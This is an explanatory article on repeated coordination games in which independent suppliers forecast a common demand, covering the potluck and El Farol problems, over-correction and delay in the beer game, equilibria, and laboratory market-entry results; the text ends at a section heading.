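# Excess and shortage in repeated games where independent suppliers forecast a common demand

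## What is the potluck problem, and what counts as excess or starvation?

In the potluck problem, 100 people eat dinner together every week, and each decides how much food to bring without telling the others. They can base this decision only on how much food arrived in total at earlier dinners and how much the group wanted to eat. If they bring too little, some of them go hungry, and if they bring too much, food is wasted. *The Potluck Problem* (Enumula and Rao, 2008) named the game and proposed it as a model of electricity grids with many small producers, computing sold on demand, and stock-keeping in supply chains. The paper appeared in *Economics Letters* in 2010.

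In the formal version, each guest brings a quantity of food each week, from zero up to a maximum that can differ between guests. The sum of these quantities is total supply, S. Each guest's appetite changes from week to week, and the sum of the appetites is total demand, D. Enumula and Rao treat all the food as a single dish, so only the two totals matter. They call a dinner starvation when S is below D and excess when S is above D. The gap is D minus S, which is positive in starvation and negative in excess.

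A guest therefore has to predict both how hungry the group will be and what the other 99 will bring. The second is harder to predict, because the other 99 are trying to work out the same thing from the same record.

Three terms from game theory recur in the literature. A best reply is the action with the highest payoff for an agent, given what it believes the others will do. If a guest wants the dinner to balance, expects a demand of 100 portions and believes the others will bring 97, the best reply is to bring three. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, as when a guest rolls a die to decide between a large dish and a small one. Enumula and Rao also use the word "equilibrium", but they mean that supply equals demand. A dinner that balances in this sense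 need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a guest who paid for an expensive dish might prefer to have brought less.

### Three measures of mismatch

Over a run of dinners, "mismatch" can mean any of three quantities, and a group can do well on one and badly on another. The average gap shows whether the group tends to bring too little or too much. The spread of the gap around its average, measured for example by the standard deviation, shows how much the gap varies from dinner to dinner. The size of each week's gap, ignoring its sign and then summed or averaged over the weeks, measures how much food guests waste or go without.

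Four weeks are enough to pull these apart. The figures are invented, in portions:

| Week | Demand | Supply | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | +20 | starvation |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | −20 | excess |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | +30 | starvation |
| 4 | 100 | 130 | −30 | excess |

Supply and demand both total 400 portions over the month, so the average gap is zero, but every dinner had either too little food or too much. Over the month, guests went without 50 portions and threw away another 50, and the standard deviation of the gap is about 25. A second group that falls exactly 10 portions short every week has a bias but no spread. It misses by 40 portions over the month, compared with 100 for the first group. Judging the groups by their average gap would therefore favor the first, even though it missed by more.

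The average is misleading because last week's leftovers cannot feed this week's guests. It is more informative when suppliers can store the surplus. Radziszewska, Kowalczyk and Nahorski (2014), in *El Farol Bar problem, Potluck problem and electric energy balancing*, discuss storage in microgrids, small local power networks that can run disconnected from the main grid. Enough batteries or flywheels could remove the imbalances, but storage is expensive and small networks seldom have much of it. Without storage, they argue, supply that oscillates around the right level is inadequate, because each imbalance wastes power or puts devices at risk.

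A small average shortfall doesn't show that a learning rule balances supply and demand. Enumula and Rao simulated 1,000 dinners with 100 agents. Under the learning rule they reject as unable to reach balance, mean supply was 47,580 units and mean demand was 48,200, a shortfall of only about 1.3 percent.

### The El Farol problem

Much of the evidence on the potluck problem comes from an older game that reverses it. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go to a bar. He based the bar on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people go, so a person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more. (Arthur left the case of exactly 60 open; later authors mostly count it as comfortable.) The people do not talk to one another beforehand, and they know only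 the attendance in past weeks.

Arthur was interested in what happens when everyone shares a forecast. If everyone believes that few will go, everyone goes, and if everyone believes that most will go, nobody does, so either belief turns out false. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later note on his website, Arthur compares this to the Liar's Paradox. No forecasting method can be right for everybody, because it would be wrong if everybody used it. In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang recast the problem as the minority game, in which agents choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win.

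In the El Farol problem, agents choose whether to use a fixed capacity of 60 seats, whereas in the potluck problem they choose how much to provide. An overcrowded bar corresponds to starvation, since more people want seats than there are, and empty seats correspond to excess.

Challet, Marsili and Ottino use the same three measures in *Shedding light on El Farol*: average attendance minus capacity, the squared fluctuations of attendance, and the absolute difference between attendance and capacity, which they read as wasted resources, whether through empty seats or crowding. They measure the fluctuations around capacity rather than around the average, so their figure combines bias with spread. This matters when comparing results across papers, because a bar that drew exactly 70 people every week would have no spread by the usual definition but a large fluctuation by theirs.

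They also argue that getting the average right is trivial. If people ignore the past and each attend with a fixed probability of 0.6, they will fill 60 seats on average, with a standard deviation of about five people from night to night. They think the real question is whether agents who learn can get the fluctuations below that. Their argument makes the best-known result about the bar, Arthur's finding that attendance in his simulations averaged 60, somewhat less impressive.

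### Does the potluck game generalise El Farol?

Enumula and Rao say that the El Farol bar problem is a special case of the potluck problem. They fix demand at 60 every week and let each guest bring either nothing, which stands for staying at home, or one unit, which stands for going to the bar. If supply falls short one week, everybody brings a unit the next, and there are 100 units for a demand of 60. Everybody then brings nothing, and the swing repeats, much as it does at the bar. Papakonstantinou and Pinson (2016) repeat the claim in passing in *Population Dynamics for Renewables in Electricity Markets*, describing the potluck game as El Farol with a varying threshold.

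The argument is inconsistent about which outcome counts as excess. In the formula, each person who goes to the bar adds to supply, so if 80 people go, supply is 80 against a demand of 60, which is excess by definition. But Enumula and Rao then explain the analogy in terms of seats. They say an under-crowded bar resembles excess because it wastes places, and an overcrowded bar resembles starvation, which would make the night with 80 people a case of starvation.

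The seats reading is the natural one for a bar. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* treats El Farol as a small market in which attendance is the demand and the seats are a fixed supply. The formula fits this reading if staying at home counts as bringing one unit and demand is set at 40. When 80 people go to the bar, 20 stay at home, so supply is 20 against a demand of 40, and the result is starvation, as it should be. The slip therefore does not invalidate the claim, but it matters to anyone applying a result from one game to the other, because a bar that is usually too full corresponds to too little food, while the printed formula would give too much.

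In some games, it is right to count attendance as supply. Papakonstantinou and Pinson build one in which wind and solar producers each offer either full capacity or nothing in the day-ahead electricity market. Attending means offering capacity, so high attendance means excess supply. If most producers offer full capacity, the day-ahead price falls and those who held back do better.

Radziszewska and colleagues raise a different objection, that the players in the two games want different things. In their version of El Farol, a person wins by going when the bar is uncrowded or staying home when it is crowded, and loses otherwise. No outcome pleases everybody, because the 40 at home lose if 60 people go, and the 61 at the bar lose if 61 go. But at the potluck, the guests all win if supply equals demand and all lose otherwise. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement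 Learning*, use the term "team game" for games like this, in which each agent receives the payoff of the whole group.

Suppose that 99 of the 100 people can talk to one another but the last one cannot. At the bar, the 99 could agree that 59 of them will go and 40 will stay at home, taking turns over the weeks. The bar is then comfortable whatever the isolated person does. But each of the 40 knows that the bar will be pleasant and would rather be there, so selfish players will not keep to the agreement. At the potluck, nobody has a reason to break the agreement. The 99 can settle their own contributions and learn over time to predict the hundredth guest's, so the remaining imbalance should be small. Radziszewska and colleagues conclude that communication solves the potluck problem but not El Farol. They did not simulate the 99-person case, but their reasoning seems right given the payoffs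 they assume.

Those payoffs are the weak point. Radziszewska and colleagues credit the all-or-nothing potluck payoff to Enumula and Rao, whose paper contains no payoff function. The closest it comes is a remark that the dinner is enjoyable when there is neither starvation nor excess. The El Farol payoff is also only one of several in use. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) give a person a gain for attending an uncrowded bar, a loss for attending a crowded one, and zero for staying home in either case. With those payoffs, people who stay home do not gain from a crowd, so interests are less opposed, though each person still considers only their own evening.

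Arguably, Enumula and Rao showed that the two systems have similar dynamics, and this similarity survives the relabelling. Whether one *game* generalises the other also depends on payoffs, so the question can't be answered for the potluck until someone specifies its payoffs.

### What the original paper leaves open

The missing payoff function matters beyond that dispute. Enumula and Rao call an agent rational if it plays only best replies to its beliefs, but a best reply is the action with the highest payoff, and they never define the payoffs. In El Farol, a payoff function determines the best reply. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a study of language-model agents, uses a version in which going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70 percent attend and loses 2 otherwise, while staying at home earns 1. An agent maximising its expected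 reward should therefore go unless it puts the chance of a crowd above 75 percent.

A potluck guest who thinks the dinner is as likely to end up 10 portions short as 10 portions over cannot make such a calculation, because it depends on whether hunger is worse than waste. If a missing portion did three times the harm of a wasted one, a sensible group would aim above average demand every week, and a steady excess would be good planning.

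The all-or-nothing payoff is a poor way to fill the gap. It makes a dinner that is one portion short as bad as a dinner with no food at all. If no guest can feed the whole company alone, it also makes everybody bringing nothing a Nash equilibrium, since no single guest could turn the loss into a win. It also does not fit the way Enumula and Rao report their results, which they grade by the amount of excess or starvation.

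The second omission is a rule for turning a forecast into a contribution. Enumula and Rao describe in detail how a guest predicts total demand, but they don't say how the guest decides how much to bring, which is the next step in their algorithm. Arthur's bar problem doesn't need a separate rule because the forecast determines the action. A person who expects fewer than 60 people to attend goes to the bar.

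Even when every guest at the potluck forecasts demand correctly, supply can miss it, depending on how the guests divide the work. Suppose 100 guests brought 90 portions in total last week, demand was 100, and every guest correctly expects 100 again. If each brings one portion, supply equals demand. If each repeats last week's contribution and adds 10 portions to close the gap alone, supply is 1,090.

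Dividing the forecast demand equally requires knowing how many guests there are, and Enumula and Rao do not list that number among the things guests can observe. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) makes the same point about the bar, where a customer can count the seats but not the people who might have come. Enumula and Rao's simulation must have contained some sharing rule, because average supply was so close to average demand. Without knowing that rule, a reader cannot tell how much of the reported mismatch came from poor forecasts and how much from how the agents acted on them.

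## Why does supply overshoot when everyone reacts to the same shortage?

The simplest way to turn past totals into a contribution is to repeat last week's amount and correct it. Suppose demand is constant, and each of N guests adds a fraction k of last week's gap to what they brought before. (After an excess they bring less.) Together they add Nk times the gap. This product is the total response, K. Whatever part of the gap the guests fail to fill, or overfill, is the gap at the next dinner:

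next gap = (1 − K) × last gap

If K is below 1, the gap shrinks every week and supply approaches demand without overshooting. If K is 1, the guests close the gap in one week. If K is between 1 and 2, they overshoot by less than the previous gap, so a shortage becomes a smaller excess, then an even smaller shortage. If K is above 2, each gap is larger than the one before. The table shows ten guests who face a demand of 100 portions and start with a supply of 80.

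| k | K | Supply in weeks 1 to 4 | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 80, 90, 95, 97.5 | steady approach |
| 0.10 | 1 | 80, 100, 100, 100 | balance in one week |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 80, 110, 95, 102.5 | shrinking swings |
| 0.20 | 2 | 80, 120, 80, 120 | endless swings |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 80, 130, 55, 167.5 | growing swings |

Even covering only a quarter of the shortage, as each guest in the last row does, can be too much, because the safe fraction depends on the size of the group. It must be below 2/N, which is 20 percent for ten guests and 2 percent for 100, and the guests may not know N. If a group with k = 0.15 doubles from ten guests to 20, K rises from 1.5 to 3 and the dinners become unstable, although nobody has changed their habits. The guests need not be alike, since K is the sum of their individual fractions.

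Supply overshoots in this model, even though nobody misjudges demand, because each guest corrects as though the others would keep their contributions unchanged. If the others did, covering the whole shortage alone (k = 1) would be a guest's best reply. When every guest does this, K equals N, and three guests are enough to produce growing swings. Enumula and Rao trace their "rational" learning to this kind of reasoning, which Cournot introduced in 1838 for two competing firms, each expecting the other to repeat its last move.

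### How swings become a steady shortage

Swings cannot grow forever, because no guest can bring fewer than zero portions and each can carry only so many. These limits can also push average supply away from demand. With K = 2.5, the ten guests bring nothing in week 5, and from then on supply alternates between 250 and 0, an average of 125 and so an excess over the demand of 100. If each guest can carry at most 15 portions, the same habit leads supply to alternate eventually between 150 and 25, an average of 87.5 and so a shortage.

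The bias is easiest to see in the all-or-nothing version that Enumula and Rao used to compare the potluck with El Farol. Supply alternates between 100 and 0 while demand stays at 60. Average supply is 50, so the group is on average ten units short per week, even though every supplier moves in the right direction every time. Storage would not fix this, since the 40 units left over one week cannot cover the 60 missing the next. Average supply is 50 whatever the demand, so a demand of 40 would give an average excess of ten. No small k softens the reaction here, because a shortage of one unit triggers the same response as a shortage of 60.

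### Delay

Suppose now that guests must buy their food before they hear how last week's dinner went. They can correct only the gap from the week before that:

next gap = last gap − K × the gap before it

Suppose the gap is multiplied by the same number λ every week. Then λ² − λ + K = 0, and the swings die out only if both solutions for λ are smaller than 1 in size. *Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022), a study of harvests set from outdated population counts, uses a standard test for equations of this form. Applied here, the test shows that K must be between 0 and 1, so one week of delay halves the stable range. Supply also starts to overshoot at a much lower K, once K exceeds one quarter and the solutions become complex numbers.

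With K = 1, which closed the gap at once in the table, supply now runs 80, 80, 100, 120, 120, 100 and then repeats. The third dinner balances, but the guests are still responding to the shortage at the second, so they add another 20 portions. With K = 1.5, the sequence is 80, 80, 110, 140, 125, 65, 27.5, and the swings grow. Longer delays lower the limit on K, to about 0.62 with two weeks of delay and 0.45 with three, according to another result that Lawson and Braverman cite.

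Guests could fix this by subtracting the corrections already on their way before adding new ones. Each gap would then again be (1 − K) times the last, and the limit on K would return to 2. But each guest knows only their own pending correction. If each of 100 guests subtracts just that amount, the group accounts for only 1 percent of the food that is coming.

### The beer game

The best evidence on how people handle such delays comes from the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order beer from the next link up, without talking to one another, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case costs $0.50 a week in stock and $1 a week on back order. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987, published in *Management Science* in 1989) analyzes 11 games with 44 players, excluding others because of errors in the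 players' records. Customer demand was four cases a week, rose to eight in week 5, and stayed there.

This single step produced large swings in every game. Stocks ran out and then piled up in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and costs were ten times what a good ordering rule would have achieved with the same information.

Sterman then estimated the rule that each player seemed to follow:

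order = expected incoming orders + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

The supply line is the beer that a player has ordered but not yet received. α, which plays a similar role to k, is the share of the shortfall that the player orders each week. β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. The rule worked best with both set to 1. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the beer on its way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

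One factory player ignored beer already on order (β = 0) and ordered about two thirds of the missing beer (α = 0.65) three weeks in a row before any of it arrived. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, though the distributor's had peaked at 20, and the player later had 69 cases in stock. A factory player on another team ordered 35 percent of any shortfall after counting all the beer already on order, and that player's orders varied slightly less than the distributor's.

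When Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew orders that rose and fell. They blamed customers for a cycle they had caused themselves, and many thought better demand forecasts would have helped. Cooks at a potluck could easily make the same mistake, because guests' appetites do vary.

Players in the beer game form a supply chain, unlike potluck guests, who all supply the same dinner. They also hold stock, which makes some overshoot correct. Sterman (2015) explains in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that after demand rises, a firm must produce more than it ships for a while to rebuild the stock it lost during the delay. In his simulation of one firm, a 20 percent rise in orders pushed production starts up by more than 42 percent, with no oscillation afterwards. A potluck without storage has no stock to rebuild, so any supply above demand is waste.

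Overlooking the supply line is probably a bigger problem for independent suppliers than for players in the game. Sterman finds it implausible that a real manager would forget the firm's own orders, but he argues that in many markets each competitor holds part of the total supply line and knows little about the rest. He notes that the markets for commercial construction, farm commodities and electronic components, which combine this ignorance with long delays, are among the least stable.

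Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that orders still swung when every player knew the distribution of customer demand. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, removed uncertainty about demand by announcing that customers would order four cases every week and displaying this on every screen. Each chain started in balance, and costs would have been lowest if every player had ordered four. None of the ten teams stayed close to that. Leaving out two extreme teams, factory orders averaged 19 cases a week and their peaks averaged 215. When deciding how much to order, the median player took into account 8 percent of the cases already ordered but not yet received. Some players wrote afterwards that they knew four was right but did not trust their teammates to order it, so they wanted a little extra in stock. They could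 get this only by ordering more than four, which put their supplier into shortage and started the swings.

Language-model agents do better in some respects. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four models in a version of the beer game. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 counted between 47 and 90 percent of the supply line, depending on the model and the position in the chain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted at most 27 percent, less than Sterman's average player. Yet in normal weather, even Sonnet's orders varied less than customer demand at every link. In the paper's simulation of a chain with Sterman's average human values, factory orders varied almost four times as much as demand.

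The likely reason is that Sonnet closed less than a tenth of any stock shortfall per day, compared with about a quarter per period for Sterman's players. A small enough correction can keep a chain stable even when the agents mostly ignore what they have already ordered. But Sonnet's chain cost 77 percent more to run than one with a simple restocking rule, mainly because it held more stock.

### Shared forecast errors

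Supply can also miss demand because the guests' forecasts are wrong in the same direction. This can look like over-correction from outside, but it works differently. Suppose each guest's contribution is off by a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two guests have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is then

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

The first term is what N independent errors would give, and the second comes from the correlation between pairs. For 100 guests with σ = 1, the standard deviation of the total is 10 if the errors are independent, because most of them cancel. It is 100 if the errors are identical, and 33 at a correlation of only 0.1. Two guests who compared notes would hardly notice a correlation that weak, but it more than triples the group's error. However large the group, the error per guest never falls below σ√ρ, or about 0.32 in this example.

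In this calculation, last week's gap has no effect on this week's. A hundred guests who all believe the same wrong weather forecast will bring the wrong amount even if they never react to a shortage. Lowering k would not help them; they need different sources of information. Different sources would not help guests who over-correct, because they all know the exact size of the gap and respond to it too strongly.

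Alternating shortage and excess is poor evidence of over-correction when demand varies. If everyone uses the naive forecast and shares the work perfectly, supply equals last week's demand. A week of high demand then tends to bring a shortage followed by an excess, even though nobody has over-corrected. A clean test holds demand constant and tells everyone so, as Croson and colleagues did. Their result seems to be the strongest evidence that people over-correct even when they have only one another's behavior to forecast.

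### The 2014 simulations

Radziszewska and colleagues simulated the potluck with 100 suppliers and three patterns of demand: linear, random, and a fast sine wave. Each supplier used a weighted mixture of simple predictors, such as the average, the median or the trend of recent demand. Imbalances were easier to reduce when demand changed less, because the predictors worked better. But even with linear demand, the suppliers could not match supply to demand, and the oscillations were still visible.

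The proposed explanation for the overshoot is over-correction. The suppliers use the same algorithm and data, so they make similar decisions, and each tries to fix the imbalance alone. In the model, this means k is close to 1 and K is close to 100. If that were literally true, supply would jump between its upper and lower limits almost every week.

There is another possible explanation. The learning algorithm, as they describe it, forecasts only demand. If each supplier simply brought one hundredth of its own forecast, last week's supply would have no influence on this week's and there would be nothing to over-correct. The swings could then come from the predictors. One of these picks a past value at random, for instance, and another mirrors demand around its recent average. Without the rule that turned forecasts into contributions, which is also missing from Enumula and Rao's paper, it is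 hard to say which explanation is right. A completely flat demand would settle it, because every predictor on the list would then return the correct value and any remaining swing would have to be over-correction. (How much the weighting of forecasts helps is a separate question.)

### Reducing the total response

The remedies that Radziszewska and colleagues propose make sense in terms of K, whatever caused the swings in those simulations. They did not simulate the remedies.

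An even simpler remedy is damping, in which every supplier corrects less. This needs no communication, but it is slow. If demand is constant and K is at most 1, the shortages add up to the first gap divided by K, so after an initial shortage of 20 portions, guests miss 20 portions in total at K = 1 and 200 at K = 0.1. If demand rises by a fixed amount c every week, the dinner settles at a permanent shortage of c/K.

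A smaller K works better when demand varies randomly. If weekly demand is independent with variance σ², the variance of the gap between supply and demand is 2σ²/(2 − K). At K = 1 this is twice the variance of demand, because supply follows last week's demand, and it grows without limit as K approaches 2. So no single K is best for every pattern of demand, and suppliers who don't know how many others there are cannot choose K.

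A ceiling on orders is a cruder form of damping. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) capped each language-model agent's orders in a beer game at a fixed budget. Total costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, both now old models. The ceiling cuts off panic orders but leaves small corrections unchanged, so it limits the size of the swings without necessarily ending them. If it is too low, it also prevents suppliers from meeting a real rise in demand.

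Radziszewska and colleagues' first proposal is to hand out tokens in each round and let only the suppliers holding them revise their output. If m suppliers hold tokens, K falls from Nk to mk. In the example with k = 0.25, four tokens would lower K from 2.5 to 1. If each supplier tries to close the whole gap alone, one token gives perfect balance, two give endless swings, and three give growing swings. The scheme needs a central body to decide who gets the tokens, and a small number of token holders may not have enough capacity to cover a large gap.

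Their second proposal is a ranking that gives higher suppliers priority in changing their output. If the first supplier covers as much of the gap as it can and each of the others covers only what is left, the changes add up to exactly the gap and K is 1. The suppliers can agree on the ranking themselves, but lower suppliers must know what those above them have done, and some suppliers have to accept the less attractive places. Radziszewska and colleagues suggest rotating the order according to factors such as cost, or letting prices set it, though prices can also produce cycles.

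The third is direct negotiation. Suppliers who agree on shares of the gap that add up to one also get K = 1, without a fixed order. But they have to exchange more data, reveal things they might prefer to keep private, and make concessions. Radziszewska and colleagues add that fully decentralized systems tend to be slower, which may itself cause imbalances. In the delay model, if negotiating takes a whole extra round, swings stop dying out once K reaches 1, unless the suppliers also subtract the corrections they have already agreed. A central controller would avoid the bargaining, but it needs full control over every source, scales poorly, and leaves the whole network exposed if it fails.

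Experiments suggest that sharing information helps less than this reasoning implies. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of language models as stand-ins for human subjects, reports Croson and Donohue's finding that sharing inventory information reduced the swings in the beer game but did not eliminate them. When Croson and colleagues publicly explained the cost-minimizing rule to all players, including the need to count outstanding orders, the swings became much smaller, but the median player still counted only 10 percent of those orders. Long and colleagues tested language models and found that sharing current customer demand lowered costs for every model, while sharing data on stocks and pending orders helped little and often made the swings worse.

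## What does equilibrium predict, and do people reach it?

Guests who knew this week's demand and how many of them were coming would not need to react to past dinners. If 100 guests face a demand of 100 portions and can divide food as finely as they like, each brings one portion and the dinner balances. For guests who care only about the balance, this is a Nash equilibrium, because when the other 99 bring one portion each, the best reply is to bring one. Any other division that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium too, but equal shares are the only one that treats everybody alike, so guests can arrive at it without talking. (Guests who also mind the cost of their own dish may want to bring less, which is a different problem.)

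The solution depends on knowing the size of the group. If all 100 guests believe there are only 80 of them, each brings 1.25 portions and supply is 125. It also depends on what each guest can carry. If half of them can bring only half a portion, the others must bring 1.5 each, which they will do only if they know about those limits. Enumula and Rao allow for unequal limits, but these can't have mattered much in their simulation, because an equal share of average demand was 482 units and even the smallest producer could supply 500.

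When demand varies, guests have to divide a forecast instead. If each of the 100 guests brings one hundredth of their own forecast, supply equals the average forecast, and the gap between supply and demand is the error in that average.

Indivisible dishes can prevent guests from contributing equally, even if the guests know everything. If a dinner for 100 guests needs 60 dishes and each guest brings one whole dish or nothing, an equal share would be six tenths of a dish, which nobody can bring.

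### Which 60 guests?

Any outcome in which exactly 60 guests bring a dish and the other 40 bring none is a Nash equilibrium. If one of the 60 dropped out, the dinner would be a dish short, and if one of the 40 joined in, a dish would go to waste. These are pure equilibria, meaning nobody randomizes, and there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, the number of ways to choose 60 people from 100. *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) derives the same formula for the bar.

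Nothing in the game favors one of these sets over another. The guests are alike and see the same totals. If they all apply the same fixed rule to those totals, they all make the same decision, and the dinner gets 100 dishes or none. To get 60, the guests must either differ or randomize.

Only one equilibrium has every guest randomizing in the same way. A guest's dish is useful if the other 99 guests bring 59 or fewer, and wasted if they bring 60 or more. If a missing dish and a wasted one do equal harm, a guest is indifferent when these two cases are equally likely. This happens when everyone brings a dish with a probability very close to 0.6.

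Supply then averages 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. Challet and colleagues use this as the benchmark for learning agents to beat. Supply matches demand exactly in about 8 percent of weeks and misses it by more than ten dishes in about 3 percent. The average miss, ignoring its sign, is about four dishes. If all guests react to last week's shortage or excess, as in Enumula and Rao's all-or-nothing example, supply misses demand by 50 dishes on average.

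Randomizing also works better in larger groups, unlike correcting a fixed fraction of the gap. With 10,000 guests and a demand of 6,000 dishes, the standard deviation is 49 dishes, less than 1 percent of demand, compared with 8 percent for 100 guests. But the guests still need to know the ratio of demand to group size.

The equilibrium probability changes with the payoffs. If a missing dish does three times the harm of a wasted one, guests are indifferent when the chance that their dish will be needed is one in four. Each guest then brings a dish with probability of about 0.63, and the average dinner has three dishes too many.

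Whitehead gives the equivalent condition for the bar. Let G be the payoff from going on an uncrowded night, B from going on a crowded one, and S from staying at home. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, the chance that at most 59 of the other 99 people go equals (S − B)/(G − B). Average attendance is therefore 60 only if S is about halfway between B and G. If G is 10, B is −2 and S is 1, the ratio is again one in four, and the bar is too full on more than 70 percent of nights. So a group in equilibrium can still miss capacity in the same direction most of the time.

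### Rotation and shared signals

Guests don't need to randomize if they can communicate once to agree on a numbered list. Guests 1 to 60 bring a dish in the first week, guests 61 to 100 and 1 to 20 bring one in the second, and the rotation continues around the list. No dinner has too many or too few dishes, and after five weeks everyone has brought three.

A shared signal can also coordinate the guests. Suppose the host draws 60 names every week and posts them. If guests expect one another to follow the list, each guest's best reply is to follow it too, for the same reason that any set of 60 is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. But the signal has to distinguish between guests. A rule such as "bring a dish if it rains" would give everyone the same instruction, producing 100 dishes or none.

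The posted list would also work at the bar, at least for one night. If 60 people are going, someone told to stay at home gains nothing by going too, because they would be the sixty-first. The agreement that Radziszewska and colleagues considered was less stable because it sent only 59 people, so those at home had some reason to try for the last seat.

Rotation determines who brings a dish, but not how many dishes to bring. If the host announces demand in advance, the guests can go further down the list in weeks when demand is high. If they learn demand only after the dinner, they have to forecast it, and they need the same forecast, or they will disagree about where on the list to stop.

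### Too much and too little at once

A group served at many separate places can have starvation and excess in the same week, but a single dinner cannot. The standard model is the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, based on cheap lunch places for day laborers (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007, *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*). N people choose among N restaurants, each of which can serve one person. If several choose the same one, one of them eats and the rest go hungry, because they have no time to walk to another. Total capacity equals total demand, so the overall gap is zero every day.

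If everyone chooses at random, the probability that nobody visits a particular restaurant is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 percent, as N grows. About 63 percent of the restaurants therefore serve a meal, and about 37 percent of the people go without lunch.

Something similar happens at a real potluck, where guests bring different dishes. If 100 guests each pick at random from a list of 100 dishes, about 37 will be missing and others will arrive twice or more. This can't happen in Enumula and Rao's model because it has only one dish, though they suggest extending it to several resources.

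Everyone eats in only N! of the Nᴺ possible outcomes, or about one in 2,750 for ten people. These outcomes are also exactly the pure equilibria, as long as the worst restaurant is worth more than half as much as the best. Someone sure of a meal at the worst restaurant would then not give it up for an even chance of a meal at the best. As at the potluck, people have no way to know which of these equilibria to play.

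Some rules that look sensible do worse than choosing at random. In *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) simulated people who avoid every restaurant that had a customer the evening before. Only 46 percent of the restaurants fill, because everyone crowds into the ones that were empty. In the earlier paper, people who have eaten try the best restaurant the next day, and only 43 percent fill.

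People do better when they tend to return to the same restaurant. Suppose a person who shared a restaurant with n − 1 others returns with probability 1/n and otherwise picks another at random. Anyone who was alone always returns, so most successful matches survive. Ghosh and colleagues found that this fills about 80 percent of restaurants. On a typical evening, roughly 60 percent have one customer and 20 percent have two.

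People who don't care where they eat can do better still. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that everyone has a place within N days if those who got a meal return to the same restaurant and the others choose among the restaurants that were empty. It should usually take much less time. If the searchers choose at random, about 37 percent of them fail each day, so 1,000 people would need little more than a week. But they must know which restaurants were empty, while a potluck guest learns only the total.

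If people do care where they eat, a planner could fill every restaurant from the first evening by assigning places and moving everybody along by one each night. Ghosh and colleagues also give a rule that reaches this rotation without a planner. Anyone who eats goes to the next-better restaurant the following evening, or to the worst if they ate at the best, and anyone who misses out returns to the same restaurant. Reaching the rotation takes at most N evenings, which may be too long for a city. The rule also requires anyone who has just eaten at the best restaurant to go willingly to the worst, which a short-sighted customer would refuse to do.

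### People in market-entry games

Most of the relevant laboratory evidence comes from market-entry games, in which players decide at the same time whether to enter a market. The payoff from entering falls as more people enter, while staying out pays a fixed amount. These games closely resemble the El Farol problem, except that crowding usually reduces the payoff gradually rather than all at once at a threshold.

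Daniel Kahneman ran an early version of the game in the 1980s. Within a few trials, the number of entrants came within one or two of the equilibrium number, although no sensible strategy was evident in the players' accounts or the statistics. He later said the result had struck him as "magical". In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) saw the same pattern in groups of 20 who knew the market's capacity. The number of entrants quickly approached equilibrium, even though the players followed very different policies.

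Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, varied the capacity at random and compared games in which staying out earned money with games in which it lost money. The total number of entrants fitted the equilibrium very well in both cases, but the large differences between individuals did not shrink with practice.

Differences between players and uncertainty about capacity spoil equal shares at the potluck, but they seem to do little damage here. Rapoport, Seale and Winter's *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players* found remarkable coordination in the totals even when players had unequal incentives. Seale and Olson's *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* (2001) found that neither complication did much harm. Players had more trouble when the game included legitimation, the idea that early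 entrants make a new kind of business more acceptable. Entering can then become more attractive as others enter, which removes the usual check on the total.

The match between total entry and equilibrium is probably less impressive than it looks. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, show that with linear payoffs, every equilibrium has an expected number of entrants between c − 1 and c, where c is the capacity. This holds whether players randomize, always do the same thing, or split into some who randomize and some who don't. An average near capacity therefore cannot show which equilibrium a group is playing, or whether it is playing one at all, since players who enter more often when entering has paid well could also produce that average. Duffy and Hopkins quote a 1998 survey by Jack Ochs, who concluded that individual behavior in all these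 experiments was inconsistent with Nash equilibrium.

### Sorting into regulars and stay-at-homes

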